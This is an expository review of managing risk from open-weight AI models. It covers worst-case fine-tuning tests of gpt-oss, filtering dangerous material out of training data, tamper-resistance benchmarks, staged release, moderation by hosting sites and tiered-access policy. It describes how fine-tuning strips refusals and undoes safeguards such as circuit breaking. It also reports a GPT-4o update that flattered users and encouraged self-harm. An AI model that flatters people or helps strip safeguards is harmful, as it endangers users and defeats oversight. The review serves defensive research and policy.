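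*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a safer version of that model, but nobody would have to switch to it.

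People who run a model themselves can turn off any filter that comes with it, and further training can remove the safeguards inside the model. A company that hosts the model can still use filters, probes and monitoring, but these protect only its own service.

Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that other people can tune, merge or compress a released model and upload the result without repeating the developer's safety tests. The developer may not know that the new version exists. If several people in different countries have changed a model before it causes harm, it can be hard to decide who is responsible.

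### Testing the worst version before release

A developer can find out before release how dangerous a modified version of its model might become, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) explains that earlier open-weight developers had mostly reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Those rates are a poor measure of the danger from a model whose refusals someone has removed.

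The OpenAI researchers played the role of a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computation but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused, and trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI never released these models.

They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, and for cybersecurity the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

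| Test | Compared with | Result for the worst-case gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four OpenAI tests | o3 | One point better on one test, worse on three |
| Biology, the same four tests | The three open-weight models | Clearly better on one test, level or slightly ahead on the others |
| Biology, four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | o3 and DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing | About the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek |
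| Cybersecurity competition problems | o3 | Worse than o3, with little or no gain from the extra training |
| Cyberattacks on simulated networks | o3 | No model succeeded without hints |

The extra training helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Part of the biology gain came from removing refusals, which couldn't help in cybersecurity because the original gpt-oss had never refused those tests. It failed them mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach, and its earlier training had already covered those skills extensively.

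Under OpenAI's policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the worst-case fine-tuned versions fell short of High in both biology and cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss-120b. Both findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

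Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open-weight models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so the comparison isn't quite even. With that training, those models might have become more dangerous than their scores suggest, which would make the risk added by gpt-oss smaller. However, the training sets were fairly small and the software tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, although SecureBio helped run some of the tests and other outside groups commented on the work.

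A low added risk can also be misleading when many developers use it to justify releasing their models. Suppose that a score of 80 on some test marks a serious danger and that the best open-weight model scores 60. Five developers then release models in turn, each scoring 4 points more than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available, but the fifth model scores 80. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers consider the total risk as well as the added risk.

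The results for gpt-oss also can't be applied to today's open-weight models. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and chemistry. Given the lag of a few months described earlier, the strongest open-weight models have probably passed ChatGPT Agent in general ability by now. That is a good reason to run the same kind of test on them, though it doesn't prove they are equally dangerous in biology. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

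### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a model never learns something dangerous, an attacker can't recover it just by removing refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on the full collection of documents, and others on collections without material related to biological threats.

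Reading hundreds of millions of documents with a language model would be expensive, so the researchers used two filters:

1. A simple program looked for words from a list of suspicious terms. It passed any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the pretraining collection.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which ones to remove.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged. A milder version used the classifier in the last stage of training, where the word list flagged 9.36% of documents. The classifier cleared nearly half of those and removed the rest, which made up 4.96% of all documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

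O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that someone with dangerous knowledge would probably know. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the original set right, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Filtering didn't reduce their general knowledge.

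The filtered models also resisted training on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. A likely explanation is that those methods suppress knowledge that is still in the weights, while a filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

Filtering the training data also helps users who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes. Tuning the filtered models on harmless encyclopedia text didn't raise their scores on the biology questions. The same tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its own activations on harmful material. A firm that tuned a model protected only by circuit breaking could therefore weaken the protection by accident.

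Filtering has several limits:

- **Supplied information.** A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences in the study withstood further training and supplied documents together. The researchers note that a person who can find the documents may not need the model much.
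- **Indirect tests.** Multiple-choice questions about related facts don't measure whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.
- **Small models.** The models handled only text, had no instruction tuning and were weaker than other models of their size. Larger models may be able to learn the same facts from fewer documents, which would make filtering harder.
- **Lost material.** The filters also removed many harmless documents, possibly with effects that standard tests don't detect.

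O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that even 10,000 fine-tuning steps aren't much of a barrier for someone who already has the hardware and software. They think good training data may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous data would need rarer expertise. But nobody has measured how much such data an attacker would need.

OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general capabilities but was trained without this reduction. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset still leaves plenty to learn from, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject completely. Casper and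 colleagues conclude that the details of the filtering matter, but developers rarely publish enough of them for outsiders to compare methods.

Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. It can keep out precise technical facts, which appear in a small share of documents. It works less well against tendencies such as writing insults or complying with harmful requests, which don't depend on special knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic text from the training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate. Filtering is also difficult for cybersecurity, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to find a flaw as to repair it.

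O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite scientific documents to include errors, then mixed the false versions into the training data. Combining them with filtering worked no better than filtering alone, and training on them often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology helped the models guess the answers.

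### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also train a finished model so that later changes are less likely to remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of these defences often claim resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but in other researchers' tests the best last only several hundred training steps. The defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent.

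The claims conflict partly because each research group tested its defence in its own way. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied a common test to 21 open-weight models, including some with special defences. The researchers subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering and measured how fully it then complied with harmful requests. They also measured its general ability and disregarded tampering that reduced this by more than 10%, since a badly damaged model may comply without being much use. They found that tampering could make every model highly harmful while preserving most of its ability.

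This result applies to models that depend on refusals. Hossain and colleagues didn't evaluate models that lack the dangerous knowledge, so the result isn't evidence against data filtering. For refusals, the realistic aim is to make tampering slower and more expensive. Casper and colleagues accept that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and they doubt whether current defences make tampering expensive enough to matter.

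### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release lets a developer learn how people misuse a model while the developer can still intervene. The developer might give the model to a small group of testers, then offer it through an API, and publish the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong. A fine-tuning API could be one of these stages. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer would normally not restrict the training data at that stage, because it wants to see what people will do once they have the weights.

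This is the reverse of how OpenAI and Microsoft screen tuning jobs, and it makes sense only if the developer monitors the tuned models closely and can shut them down. It may also miss the most serious misuse, because someone who expects the weights to be released in a few months can wait and avoid being monitored.

Split deployment falls between an API and a full release. The user runs some of the model's layers, and the developer keeps the rest on its own servers. This gives the user some control, and the developer can still end access. The main drawback is delay, because the two computers have to exchange data for every token. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, communication adds 50 seconds to a 1,000-token answer. An attacker might also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and researchers don't yet know how many layers a developer has to keep back to prevent this.

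A developer could instead tie a model to particular secure chips, or encrypt it so that it works only with inputs the developer has prepared. Casper and colleagues think both methods currently suit only special cases. Encrypted computation, for example, is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, about a hundredth the size of a small language model. All these arrangements stop protecting the model once the developer publishes the full weights.

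### Moderation by hosting sites

Websites that distribute models can remove versions made for harmful purposes. This doesn't affect copies already downloaded, but it makes a model harder to find, especially for people with little technical skill. Casper and colleagues report that people have tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

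The number of models makes moderation difficult. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025. If a basic safety test took one hour on a processor that costs $2 an hour, testing two million models once would cost $4 million, and people keep uploading new ones. A site would probably have to concentrate on popular models, user complaints and suspicious descriptions. Casper and colleagues say that hosting sites can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

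Better ways to trace a model's origin would help a hosting site that has found one harmful model look for related ones instead of testing every model. Researchers have developed statistical tests that compare two sets of weights and estimate whether one model came from the other. Developers can also put a watermark in the weights, a hidden pattern that identifies the model later. Neither tool prevents misuse, and a watermark that is hard to remove may also be easier to notice.

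### How much risk does release add?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that there are fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard open-weight models. The evidence on tampering supports this conclusion, but people disagree about whether it justifies restricting release.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that the real problem is access to fine-tuning, which closed models would still offer if releasing weights were banned. He points out that Qi and colleagues weakened safeguards both by fine-tuning open weights and by fine-tuning a closed model through its provider's API.

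Gomes also argues that restricting open weights has drawbacks. Most countries can't train advanced models. Only 39 have public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer graphics processors. Open weights let organisations elsewhere adapt a model to their own languages and laws without sending data abroad. He expects that without this option, some would turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers or illegal suppliers, where there is less oversight.

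His evidence for that last prediction is indirect. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees used prohibited AI tools. Both show that people get around restrictions, but neither is about restrictions on model weights, so they can't be used to estimate how many people would find another way to get a capable model rather than give up.

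Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards in both API and open-weight models, but that doesn't make their risks equal. Toh and Jain reply that a provider can detect harmful tuning through its API and withdraw the model, which nobody can do with downloaded weights. This somewhat overstates a provider's ability to detect harmful tuning, since the auditing agent described earlier missed many harmful cases, but a provider can keep checking. Suppose 64 customers are misusing tuned models, and each month the provider finds and shuts down half of those still running. After six months, only one would remain, whereas the developer couldn't have stopped any of the 64 customers if they had downloaded the weights.

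By the scores given earlier, people who tune open weights can also start from a stronger model than OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers can. A provider can withhold its best model from tuning, but a developer loses that option once it releases the model's weights.

How much risk a release adds depends on what the model can do and on what people can already get. If a model can't give meaningful help with a serious attack, removing its refusals may make it offensive without making it very dangerous. If an equally capable model is already public, keeping a new one closed achieves little, because a customer banned from an API can download the older model. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but advised the government to prepare to act as capabilities grew. Open-weight models have become much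 stronger since then, so that finding should be reassessed.

Gomes would put the controls in the hardware. Future chips could keep a signed record of large training runs and stop working at full capacity if their owner missed regular compliance checks. This would take years to have much effect, because existing chips would remain in use and manufacturers would have to agree to the change. It also fits poorly with the problem he starts from, the removal of a model's safeguards, because that takes very little computation and his proposed rules record only training runs above a certain size.

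### What outside study contributes to safety

Open weights also make models safer by letting more people examine them. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Much of the evidence on fine-tuning and safeguards comes from such research. Nadaf's work on emergent misalignment needed a model's weights, and Hossain and colleagues could compare defences because other researchers had published their protected models. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so that others could study how a lack of knowledge appears inside a network.

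This work doesn't always need the strongest models. O'Brien and colleagues learned a lot from models with 6.9 billion parameters, so a limit on frontier releases would still allow similar studies. But Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code suggest that some effects may appear only in large models. A developer could give selected researchers access to a closed model's weights, but the developer would then decide who may look for faults in its product.

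*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable and calls for society to become more resilient to their risks. Wallace and colleagues also recommend investing in protection against biological and cyber threats. This protection works whichever model an attacker uses, but it takes time to build, and a developer can't count on it being ready by the release date.

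### Matching access to capability

Several proposals would leave most models open and restrict only the most dangerous, and some developers already have such policies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta's framework allows the company to release a model with moderate risk if it takes suitable precautions, but not one with high risk. Meta wrote this policy itself and decides how to apply it.

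Toh and Jain want public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to make these decisions. They propose three tiers:

| Tier | Intended use | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| Exploration | Research, development and business | Users who register and identify themselves, with stricter rules for stronger models | Open or restricted |
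| Frontier | Work with the most capable systems | Approved organisations, with full records of use | Not available for download |

An assessor would rate each model on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating would determine the model's tier. A model with modest capability that could act for long periods without supervision might therefore be placed in the frontier tier, even if its developer meant it for teaching.

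One safety criterion is whether a model's safeguards survive harmful fine-tuning. If they don't, the model gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves up a tier until its developer provides better evidence. Applied strictly, this rule would penalise every model that Hossain and colleagues tested, including one with only 0.6 billion parameters. That would defeat the purpose of an open learning tier. It would be more sensible to require durable safeguards only for models with dangerous abilities.

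The boundary of the frontier tier is also hard to set. If "frontier" means close to the best current model, a system could become eligible for release just because newer ones have overtaken it, even though it can do as much harm as before. A fixed limit based on dangerous capabilities avoids this, but would eventually cover most new models and leave the open tiers further and further behind. Either limit would also need international agreement, because a US or European rule wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights that anyone in the world can download.
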